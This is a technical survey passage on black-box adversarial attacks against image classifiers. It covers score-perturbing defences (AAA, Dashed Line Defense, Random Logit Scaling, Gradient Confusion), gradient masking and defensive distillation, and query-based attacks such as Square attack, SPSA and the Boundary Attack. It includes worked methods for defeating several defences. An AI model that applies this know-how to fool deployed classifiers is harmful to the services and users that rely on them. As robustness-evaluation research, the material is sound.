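A provider can also add noise to the logits only when the model's confidence is low, because attacks have to pass through the region where classes are nearly tied. Aithal and Li (2022) describe this defence in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. On ImageNet, adding noise of 0.1 whenever the top probability was below 0.3 cut attack success to almost zero and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

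Boundary Defense performed much worse in later tests. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested it with noise of 1 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. NES still succeeded on 78.4% of images and Square attack on 87.8%, while the defence lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. In some of those successes, the noise itself may have flipped the label.

### Dashed Line Defense

A deterministic defence adds no random noise that an attacker could remove by averaging repeated queries. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), published in 2022, replaces the margin, here the top logit minus the runner-up, with a misleading value. Its linear version divides the range of margins into intervals and, within each one, makes the reported margin rise as the real margin falls. With intervals of length 6, it reports a margin of 1.0 as 5.0 and a margin of 0.9 as 5.1, so an attacker who lowers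 the reported margin within an interval raises the real one. An attacker who knows this can raise the reported margin instead. A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent that.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, broke AAA-sine with an attack that changes direction whenever it gets stuck. It lowers the reported margin until 23 attempts in a row fail, then raises the margin until it gets stuck again. Dashtbani and colleagues use the same idea in their Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it increased Square attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per success rose from 115 to 2,946.

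Fu and colleagues' own defence makes the reported margin jump. They also use intervals of length 6. If b is the start of the interval and r is how far the true margin lies above b, the service reports one of two values:

upper value = b + 1.8 + 0.7r

lower value = b + 1.8 − 0.3r

The choice alternates between strips of the interval, each 0.12 wide. The service changes only the top class's score, which remains the highest.

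The cat photograph has a margin of 1.00, which the service reports as 2.50. Suppose the attacker finds an image with a margin of 0.90, which falls in a strip that uses the lower value. The service reports 1.53, so the attacker keeps the image. At margins of 0.80 and 0.70, the service reports 2.36 and 1.59. Both are higher than 1.53, so the attacker rejects those images. To get past this point, the attack must jump straight to an image that gets a wrong label or sometimes accept an image with a higher reported margin.

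Fu and colleagues tested four search tactics, all based on Square attack, with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended models classified correctly. The table shows a WideResNet-50's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers are better for the attacker. Simulated annealing often accepts worse images at first and does so less often later.

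| Tactic | No defence | Input noise 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Accept half of the worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Dashed Line Defense had the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%, compared with 53.1% for Qin and colleagues' input noise and 36.8% for AAA-sine. It also did best on the other two networks, with worst cases of 66.3% and 81.4%. But simulated annealing, the tactic that did the most damage to it, is a poor attack on any model and left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The comparison is therefore little evidence of what a capable attacker could do.

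An attacker who knows the settings can recover the true margin from a single answer, although Fu and colleagues say that the attacker cannot tell whether a reported margin is an upper or a lower value. Their formulas keep both kinds of value within the interval, with lower values never above b + 1.8 and upper values never below it. A reported 1.53 is below 1.8, so r is (1.8 − 1.53)/0.3 = 0.90. A reported 2.36 is above 1.8, so r is (2.36 − 1.8)/0.7 = 0.80. This also works on returned probabilities, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits. None of the four tactics uses this method.

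The defence should also hinder gradient estimation less than direct search. If both ends of a short probe fall in the same strip, the attacker measures the true slope multiplied by either 0.7 or −0.3. The estimated gradient then lies along the correct line, but its sign may be wrong. Fu and colleagues left the bandit attack out of their main tests because it was too weak in early trials, so their experiments don't establish whether gradient estimation is less affected.

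Fu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited queries, an attack that accepts only improvements succeeds with probability at most 0.5^⌊(6−ε)/ε⌋, where ε is the most that one step can change the margin. With ε = 0.5, this bound is about 1 in 2,000. In the experiment, however, such an attack succeeded on 27.7% of the images. The theorem assumes a starting margin of at least 6 and small steps, but many photographs may start with a smaller margin, and Square attack's changes may be too large. The proof also covers a random version of the defence, which Fu and colleagues advise against because an attacker can repeat a query until both values appear.

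The defence never changes a label, so accuracy is unaffected, but the confidence scores can be badly wrong. With only two classes in contention, a margin of 5.9 means 99.7% confidence, but the service would report a margin of 0.03, or about 51% confidence. Fu and colleagues do not report calibration error, the usual measure of how far confidence differs from accuracy.

### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' defence multiplies all the logits by the same random number m, drawn afresh for each query. Because m is positive, the order of the classes doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. The multiplication raises the ratio of any two probabilities to the power m. For the cat photograph, m = 0.5 gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and m = 5 gives it 0.99.

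They draw m uniformly from either 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Even with the narrower range, the cat photograph's logit margin of 1 is returned as a value between 0.5 and 10, with a standard deviation of 2.7. The table gives attack success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, m up to 10 | CIFAR-10, m up to 1,000 | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, m up to 10 | ImageNet, m up to 1,000 |
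|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 79.4% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 100% | 25.7% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 18.8% | 17.9% | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |
| Square | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |

The defence greatly weakens the bandit attack, which updates its gradient estimate after only two queries, but NES still succeeds on most images. The defence also has some effect on BruSLeAttack, the sparse attack that input noise barely slows. When BruSLeAttack could change ten pixels on CIFAR-10, the wider range cut its success rate from 99.1% to 54.1%, compared with 98.4% under input noise of 0.01.

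On CIFAR-10, random scaling raised the expected calibration error from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one. Input noise of 0.02 raised it about as much as the wider range did. Dashtbani and colleagues advise services that depend on accurate confidence scores to recalibrate or to choose the range carefully.

Their informed attacker averages the scores from repeated queries. Against the wider range, Square attack's success rate was 36.3% with one reading per image, 42.5% with ten and 73.2% with 100, although the last figure comes from a separate run on fewer images. With 100 readings, successful attacks used about 2,000 queries on average. Doubling the query budget from 5,000 to 10,000 barely raised the success rate, and the attacker gains far more from using those queries for repeated readings. This undermines the argument that the small gain from a larger budget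 shows the defence is robust.

Averaging isn't even necessary if the attacker can see three or more logits. Multiplying every logit by m leaves the ratios between their gaps unchanged. For the cat photograph,

(cat − dog) / (cat − bus) = (3 − 2) / (3 − 0) = 1/3,

whatever m is. If a probe raises the "dog" logit by 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.30, again for every m. The attacker can estimate the slope of this ratio without any noise from the defence and push it to zero, which is where "dog" overtakes "cat". Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, so this attack fits their setting, but they do not test it. Returning probabilities would offer more protection with the wider range, because most draws of m would round the smaller probabilities to zero.

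### Gradient Confusion

Javeri and colleagues propose a deterministic defence that is harder to undo from outside, because it uses the model's derivatives. For each query, the service takes these steps:

1. It computes the Jacobian of the logits, which gives the true gradient of the attacker's loss.
2. It works out which change to the reported loss would point the attacker furthest from that gradient.
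3. It searches for a probability vector that comes close to producing this effect, while limiting the sum of the absolute changes to 0.5.
4. It rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 and, if a different class has come out on top, restores the original one.

On ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. The provider needs access to the model's internals to use this defence, whereas the other score-changing defences need only the final scores. Each answer also takes about 15% longer.

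The next table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a budget of 1,000 queries. Random Logit Scaling uses the narrower range.

| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling | AAA-sine | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, L-infinity | 98.0% | 25.1% | 38.1% | 28.1% |
| Square, L-infinity | 99.4% | 47.3% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, L-infinity | 99.0% | 21.1% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
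| BruSLeAttack | 79.8% | 51.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |

Gradient Confusion did less well on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, where Square attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against it and 26.7% against AAA-sine. Gradient Confusion didn't reduce accuracy in any of the tests, but it changed the scores more than any other defence in the comparison. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. The 0.58 average is above the limit of 0.5, presumably because the service rescales the probabilities after the search. Javeri and colleagues do not report calibration error.

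The measured change in gradient direction is too small to explain why Square attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 30.7%. Over 100 steps of the attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the gradient implied by the returned scores was on average 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. If the loss is linear, a step 28 degrees off still achieves 88% of the full effect, and a random search would misjudge about 16% of its comparisons. The returned scores may also jump between neighbouring images as the defence's search settles on different answers, which would mislead short probes more than long ones. The experiments did not include ZOO or NES, and 1,000 queries would be a small budget for either.

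Javeri and colleagues tested Gradient Confusion on ViT-B/16 against two informed attackers, both based on Square attack. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of images and Pendulum on 30.1%, both below the unmodified attack's 33.8%. Gradient Confusion's answers are deterministic, so averaging them only wastes queries, and Pendulum was designed to attack a different defence, AAA. The highest success rates in these tests were 33.8% against Gradient Confusion, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling (with averaging) and 40.5% against AAA-sine (with Pendulum). With 1,000 images, the difference between Gradient Confusion and Random Logit Scaling could easily be chance.

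## Flat loss surfaces left by robust training

Rounding, added noise and false margins change only the scores a service returns, but training can change the classifier's loss itself. If the loss hardly varies around an image, an attacker cannot tell from the weights or the scores how to change the image, even when an adversarial example is nearby. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead to nearby adversarial examples.

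Brendel and colleagues claim that such plateaus hide both the numerical estimate and the exact gradient. They report no experiment to support this and cite only one paper, which is about adversarial training.

### How far a probe has to reach

Let t be the change to one input value, and let f be the margin that the attacker wants to push below zero. Suppose the margin is flat up to a distance w and then falls steeply:

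f(t) = 1 when t ≤ w

f(t) = 1 − 50(t − w) when t > w

With w = 0.01, the label flips at t = 0.03. The exact slope at the original image is zero, so an attacker who has the weights learns nothing from the gradient there. A symmetric difference also returns zero for any probe size h up to 0.01. For larger h, it returns −50(h − w)/(2h), which has the right sign.

Probes of random length work better. In this example, the NES estimate averages −50 times the share of probes that land past the edge.

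| Probe size h | Fixed probe | Normally distributed probe, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −7.9 |
| 0.02 | −12.5 | −15.4 |

At h = 0.005, only about one in 22 pairs of probes reaches past the edge, so the attacker needs many pairs to detect the slope. At ZOO's probe size of 0.0001, no realistic number of queries would help.

Starting from a random point also works. If the attacker may change the value by up to 0.04 in either direction and starts at a random point in that range, three in eight starts land past the edge. From most of those points, even ZOO's short probe measures the true slope of −50.

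When an image has many pixels, the shape of the plateau matters as well as its width. NES with h = 0.001 changes every input value of an Inception-v3 image at once, so each probe has an L2 length of about 0.52, over 5,000 times the length of ZOO's probe. If the plateau is a ball of radius 0.1 around the image, every NES probe leaves it. But if the loss falls only after a movement of 0.1 in one particular direction, NES would miss the slope as completely as ZOO, because its probe typically moves just 0.001 in that direction, however many pixels there are.

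### What the cited paper measured

Brendel and colleagues cite *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which does not describe a plateau of this kind. The paper studies single-step adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered by the fast gradient sign method. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained networks with the same method in three ways: using the network's own gradients, using another network's gradients, and making a small random move before taking a shorter step along the network's own gradient. The table gives error rates, with L-infinity limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 16/256 on ImageNet.

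| Network | Own gradient | Another network's gradient | Random move, then own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 71.4% | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| MNIST, single-step training | 3.6% | 18.2% | 34.1% |
| Inception-v3, ordinary training | 69.7% | 43.8% | 80.1% |
| Inception-v3, single-step training | 26.8% | 36.5% | 64.3% |

The single-step-trained Inception-v3 already misclassified 22.0% of unaltered photographs, so the attack using the model's own gradient seemed almost harmless. Adding the random move more than doubled the error rate, even though the move used up half of the allowed change. Adversarial examples still existed, but the gradient at the original image pointed away from them.

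Tramèr and colleagues considered whether training had flattened the loss and rejected the idea. The average length of the gradient fell only from 0.12 to 0.11 on MNIST and rose from 0.10 to 0.17 on ImageNet. Their plots show a loss surface that is steep and sharply curved at the image. The loss climbs along the network's own gradient for a short distance and then plateaus, while moving along another network's gradient leads to an error.

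A short probe should therefore estimate the gradient of such a network accurately, but the estimate will mislead the attacker just as the exact gradient does. A longer probe can do better. Suppose that in one direction the loss rises by 0.1 over the first 0.01 and then levels off, with a matching drop on the other side, while in another direction it rises steadily with a slope of 2. The exact slopes at the image are 10 and 2, so the gradient points mostly in the first direction, where the loss soon stops rising. A symmetric difference with h = 0.1 estimates the slopes as 1 and 2, so the estimated gradient points mostly in the second direction, where the loss keeps rising.

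Tramèr and colleagues tested only attacks that used exact gradients or examples transferred from other models. They also discussed attackers who query the model, and their conclusion was the opposite of the one Brendel and colleagues draw from their paper. They write that if the model returns confidence scores, an attacker could fool it by making a random move and then following a gradient estimated by finite differences. They estimate that this would take over 130,000 queries on ImageNet, but their formula of two queries per input value gives about four times as many for Inception-v3.

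The masking arises because single-step training rewards the network for defeating one attack. The training loss is low if the network has no adversarial examples near the training inputs, but also if its gradient points in a harmless direction. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training ends up close to the second solution. When they replaced MNIST digits with the signs of the trained network's gradient, the network still classified 43% of the resulting images correctly.

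Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training cannot change. On ImageNet, this nearly equalized the error rates under attacks using the network's own gradients (30.0%) and attacks using gradients from another network (30.4%). The defended networks remained about as vulnerable as before to white-box attacks that began with a random step or took several steps.

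A later version of the paper measures the loss from a single step as a percentage of the loss from a strong multi-step attack. Single-step training cut this percentage from 17% to 0% on one MNIST network and from 49% to 16% on another. Randomly dropping input pixels during training weakened the effect. A random move raised one network's error rate from 4.3% to 40.6% without this input dropout, but changed it only from 11.6% to 11.1% with it. Brendel and colleagues list both dropout and masking as obstacles to attackers, but here dropout during training helped to prevent masking.

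*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that gradient masking appears partway through training. Early on, single-step and multi-step attacks raise the loss by similar amounts. Later, the loss becomes sharply curved around the images, and with a perturbation limit of 8/255 the multi-step attack raises it much more than the single-step attack does. A score-based attack that re-estimates the gradient after each small update should have the same advantage, because it soon leaves the region where the gradient is misleading.

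### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation does produce a plateau with a sharp edge, but only in the probabilities. During training, it divides the logits by a high temperature T before applying softmax. The defender trains one network this way, labels the training images with its probabilities, and trains a second network of the same size on those labels at the same temperature. The defender then runs the second network at a temperature of 1, which makes the inputs to the softmax T times larger than in training, as *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) explains.

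Suppose T is 40 and the second network gives the cat photograph logits of 3, 2 and 0 after division by T. At a temperature of 1, the softmax receives 120, 80 and 0, so the probability of "cat" rounds to exactly 1 and that of "dog" is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If an attacker gradually closes the gap between the cat and dog logits, the cat probability stays above 0.999 until 83% of the gap is gone, then falls sharply. Probes before that point produce almost no change in the raw probabilities.

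Ordinary networks have a milder version of this plateau. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of a probability-based loss was 2⁻²⁰ around the original images and 2⁻¹, about half a million times larger, at the closest adversarial examples. But the target class's logit changed almost linearly between the two. An attacker who has the weights can restore the gradient by dividing the logits by T before the softmax.

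ZOO's logarithm has much the same effect without access to the network's internals. It recovers the logit gap, so in the example the attacker can measure the gap of 40 between cat and dog and track it as it shrinks at a steady rate. Temperature only multiplies the gap and its slopes by 40. Distillation should therefore give little protection against ZOO as long as the service returns every probability as a nonzero number with enough digits. Chen and colleagues did not attack a distilled network, so their published success rates do not show how often ZOO succeeds against one.

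The gradient estimate fails once a probability rounds to zero, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also notes happens in distilled networks. The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or a log gap of about 103. "Bus" trails "cat" by 120, so its probability becomes zero, and Chen and colleagues define the logarithm of zero as minus infinity. A targeted attack on "bus" then has an infinite loss at both ends of the probe, so the difference between them is undefined. Adding a tiny constant to the probabilities makes the two losses finite but equal, so the estimated slope is zero.

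The estimate also fails slightly before that limit. At a log gap of 100, the probability is only about 27 times the smallest positive 32-bit number, and its logarithm can change only in steps of about 0.04, so a probe that changes the gap by 0.01 will usually show no change. With 64-bit numbers the gap can reach about 744, so a service that computes and returns probabilities at that precision avoids this problem for "bus".

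Few services return so many digits. With scores rounded to four decimals, "dog" would read 0.0000 until the gap between the two logits fell below 9.9, about a quarter of its starting size. A probe would have to close about three-quarters of the gap before the score changed at all. Alternatively, a targeted attack could start from an image of the target class, as the partial-information version of NES does.

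### Multi-step adversarial training

Some training methods make adversarial examples harder to find by leaving fewer of them within the distortion limit. The main example is multi-step adversarial training, which alters each training image using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes several small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back inside the limit after any step that leaves it. The network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, a loss surface that curves sharply near the image is less likely to defeat it.

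A score-based attack may fail on a network with a flat loss surface even if its gradient estimate is excellent, so failure alone doesn't show whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked. An attack with long probes can help distinguish the two cases, because it may find adversarial examples that attacks using exact gradients miss.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) estimated gradients with SPSA, which uses random directions whose entries are each +1 or −1. They averaged 8,192 slope estimates at each step for up to 100 steps, which by their algorithm takes up to 1.64 million queries per image. With that many directions, the cosine formula gives a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the estimated and true gradients for a CIFAR-10 image.

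They chose a probe size of 0.01, presumably on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, because on a scale from 0 to 255 their updates of 0.01 could hardly have changed the image in 100 steps. If so, the probe is larger than the maximum change their ImageNet attacks could make, 2/255, and about a third of the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

The table compares each defence's accuracy under an attack like those in its original evaluation with its accuracy under a different attack chosen by Uesato and colleagues.

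| Defence | Images | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole model |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% | Gradients over random resizings |
| Multi-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

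The JPEG result is the most relevant to the plateau claim. Compression rounds the image's frequency components, so the loss is flat, with zero derivative, except for sudden jumps where a component crosses a rounding threshold. SPSA still broke the defence completely, because changing every pixel by 0.01 pushes many components over a threshold. Changing a single pixel by 0.0001 would rarely push even one over.

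PixelDefend cleans each image by moving it towards patterns to which a generative model assigns high probability. The cleaning takes many steps, and an exact gradient vanishes as it passes back through them. SPSA avoids this problem because it compares only the final scores. The test covered just 100 images because each query took a lot of computation, and a longer attack might have reduced accuracy further. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports a similar accuracy, 9%, using a white-box method that computes the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

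The adversarially trained network, by contrast, kept higher accuracy under SPSA than under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. The two attacks also reached similar losses on almost every image. If training had masked the network's gradients, SPSA's longer probes should have found many more errors than exact gradients did. Uesato and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive, and both methods could miss an adversarial example beyond a wide enough plateau. But Athalye and colleagues also found no sign of masking in this kind of training. They add that training on L-infinity changes gives only limited protection under other measures of distortion.

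On an undefended ImageNet network, Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA and NES, both random-direction methods, left almost identical accuracy at every batch size. With 256 estimates per step, accuracy was 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 8,192, it fell to 0% under SPSA and NES and 10% under ZOO. The researchers ran ZOO without its smaller search space or importance sampling, which puts it at a disadvantage on large images. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) later also used SPSA to check whether an architecture's robustness came from obscured gradients.

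### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that the defence had made useless, through operations with no derivative, randomness or very deep computations. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also list five results that suggest a model has masked gradients:

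- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps, which suggests that the longer attack gets stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on distortion fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the limit, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
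- A larger distortion limit does not raise the success rate.

A defense can pass these checks and still mask its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledge. Single-step adversarial training produces the reverse of the first sign, since attacks with several steps do much better against it than single-step attacks. It may not show the second sign either if the white-box attack takes enough steps to escape the curved region. Tramèr and colleagues compared single-step attacks, which is why they saw transferred examples beat attacks that used the network's own gradients.

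The second sign can also appear when the changes are too large for a gradient to predict their effect, which may be why Sparse-RS beat two gradient-based attacks on networks trained to resist sparse changes. The same gradients could still be useful for an attack that changes every pixel slightly, so evidence that gradients are misleading under one distortion measure doesn't necessarily apply under another.

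Popovic and colleagues show that the five checks are not conclusive, though they say several papers have treated them that way. Parametric noise injection showed none of the five signs in its original evaluation, yet averaging gradients removes its apparent benefit. At the larger limit of 4/255, averaging cut a noisy ResNet-50's accuracy from 60.60% to 44.50%, below the 50.94% of the network without noise. A transformer showed the same pattern at 2/255, with 42.33% accuracy without noise, 44.84% with it and 40.60% after averaging five gradients.

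The counterexample has a small gap because Popovic and colleagues rely on the original paper for the claim that the defence passes all five checks. Their own ImageNet results repeat only the comparison between single-step and many-step attacks. They recommend adding an averaging attack to the list of checks and warn that even this may miss some cases. One such case is a plateau in a deterministic model, because every repeated query returns the same flat loss. A tester needs longer probes or random starting points to find the slope beyond the plateau.

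## Comparison with direct search and label-only attacks

When the gradient is flat or misleading, an attacker can use direct search instead of estimating it. Direct search makes a trial change to the image, queries the model and keeps the change if the score improves. Any single query can therefore advance the attack, whereas the evolution strategies attack (NES) uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient before each change to the image. Estimating the gradient is more efficient only if the resulting step improves the score more than 50 direct search trials would.

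### Square attack and its relatives

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced the best-known direct search. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. The attack covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour. It then sets every value in the square to the original value plus or minus ε, clipped to the valid range.
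3. It queries the new image and keeps it if the true class's lead over the best other class has shrunk.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the budget runs out.

In a 224 by 224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3 over 10,000 queries.

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters compute weighted sums over small square patches. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given area, a square contains the most complete patches. In their tests on a ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 153 when each value in the square had its own random sign and 401 when the changed pixels were also scattered across the image. Much of the attack's efficiency therefore comes from assumptions about the network, just as the bandit attack benefits from the assumption that neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.

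SimBA tries adding or subtracting a small amount of each pattern in a mutually perpendicular set, and keeps the changes that help. Because the patterns are perpendicular, later steps cannot undo an earlier poor one. SignHunter shifts every input value by the full ε, flips the sign of the shift one block at a time, and keeps the flips that help, then repeats this with smaller blocks. If the loss is linear, its final signs match those of the gradient, so SignHunter is both a direct search and a way of estimating gradient signs.

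Andriushchenko and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives untargeted success rates, with mean queries per success in brackets.

| Attack and limit | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, L-infinity 0.05 | 96.6% (957) | 98.6% (727) | 98.0% (394) |
| SignHunter, L-infinity 0.05 | 99.0% (471) | 99.9% (129) | 99.7% (95) |
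| Square, L-infinity 0.05 | 99.7% (197) | 100% (73) | 100% (31) |
| Bandit, L2 5 | 90.2% (1,486) | 93.2% (939) | 89.8% (511) |
| SimBA, L2 5 | 64.5% (651) | 87.3% (582) | 92.1% (452) |
| Square, L2 5 | 92.9% (1,100) | 99.3% (616) | 99.2% (377) |

SimBA's average query count on Inception-v3 looks low because it excludes the images on which the attack failed, a third of the total. On images where all three L2 attacks succeeded, Square attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. Under the L-infinity limit, Square attack's median on VGG-16 was one query, so its initial random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. A limit of 0.05 is therefore an easy test for an untargeted attack.

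*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks on the same models and budgets. Square attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best of the attacks the paper classes as gradient estimation. SignHunter could equally count as direct search, so its result provides little evidence about numerical gradient estimates. At an L-infinity limit of 32/255 on a ResNet-50, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other score-based attack succeeded on 100%.

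That comparison may understate NES's performance, because Zheng and colleagues use each attack's published settings where they can, and NES was tuned for budgets of up to a million queries. When Qin and colleagues tuned its probe size, NES succeeded on every ImageNet image they tested at a perturbation limit of 0.05, with an average of 1,032 queries. With suitable settings, gradient estimation can match direct search's success rate on undefended models, but it needs more queries.

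### Fixed limits and smallest changes

Suya and colleagues conclude from their survey that gradient-estimation attacks do better when the goal is to minimise distortion, while gradient-free attacks tend to do better when distortion only has to stay within a fixed limit, especially an L-infinity limit.

The geometry suggests why. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can shift every value by the full ε, so only the signs matter, and the attack can succeed even if many of them are wrong. In the two-pixel model, a search finds the right signs within four trials. Under L2, the smallest change that works is (−0.031, 0.046), whose entries have the same ratio as the slopes, 2 and −3. The gradient gives that ratio directly, but a blind search has to find it by trial and error. With thousands of pixels, most random changes near the boundary either increase the distortion or undo the misclassification.

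A fixed L2 limit can favour either approach, depending on how tight the limit is. On a ResNet-50 with 10,000 queries, Square attack succeeded on 99.3% of images at an L2 limit of 5. Square attack did worse than Reza and colleagues' attack, which estimates gradients at the decision boundary, in the comparison described earlier, where the limit was 2. A tight limit makes the task more like finding the smallest possible change.

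Direct search also has an advantage when gradients are misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity changes, but limited their own changes to an L2 norm of 2. White-box PGD with 100 random restarts left 59.8% accuracy. The bandit attack, which estimates gradients, left 80.1%, and Square Attack, which uses direct search, left 16.7%. This supports Brendel and colleagues' claim that robust training can impede numerical gradient estimates, at least under a distortion measure that the training did not cover.

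Attacks that avoid gradients could still perform poorly. SimBA left the model with 87.6% accuracy and SignHunter with 95.9%. SimBA takes small steps, and SignHunter considers only changes of equal size at every pixel, which makes poor use of the perturbation an L2 limit allows.

### Unfair comparisons

Suya and colleagues warn that many papers compare attackers who have different information. For example, ODS-RGF estimates gradients with the help of four surrogate models, local networks that the attacker can inspect. In its original evaluation, it beat Square attack, which used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square attack the same four models in a simple way. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran Square attack only on the images for which these failed.

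| Attack | Surrogate models | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates, then Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

The surrogate models save far more queries than the choice between gradient estimation and direct search does. BlackboxBench is consistent with this, since its best score-based attack, MCG, also uses them.

Suya and colleagues also object that many evaluations use settings so easy that every attack succeeds. *RobustBlack* (2024) shows that success rates can fall sharply against harder targets. Two leading attacks, BASES and TREMBA, succeeded on 81.08% and 89.56% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 at an L-infinity limit of 4/255. Against a robust ResNet-50, they succeeded on only 2.56% and 5.24%, even with four times the budget.

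Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect. MCG's success rate fell by only 10% to 15% under the defences they tested. Their distortion limit was almost twice as large, and one of their two adversarially trained networks had been trained against changes of only 1/255.

### The Boundary Attack

A label gives an attacker no information about a change unless the change flips it. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore starts from an image that already has a wrong label. For an untargeted attack this is random noise, and for a targeted attack it is a photograph of the target class. Each step works as follows:

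1. The attack moves the image in a random direction that leaves its distance from the original unchanged.
2. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again.
3. It keeps the new image if the label remains wrong, and otherwise goes back.

If the decision boundary were flat, about half of Boundary Attack's sideways moves would still produce a wrong label, so the attack shortens those moves when the share falls much lower. It stops when its steps towards the original input become very small. Like Square Attack, it is a direct search, but it reduces the distance to the original input instead of a score.

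Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack's distortion with that of three white-box attacks. One of them, DeepFool, repeatedly steps to the nearest class boundary of a linear approximation of the model. The table converts their untargeted results to median L2 norms.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
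| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

In untargeted tests, the Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack on every network except the MNIST one. Carlini and Wagner's attack ran with its default settings and did not find the smallest possible changes, since DeepFool found smaller ones on the three ImageNet networks. In targeted tests, Carlini and Wagner's attack found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack on all three networks, with a median of 0.93 on VGG-19 compared with 1.22.

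This precision takes many queries. On a ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries, about enough to estimate the full gradient four times by symmetric differences. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 exact gradients. Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker who wants only an imperceptible change can stop much earlier.

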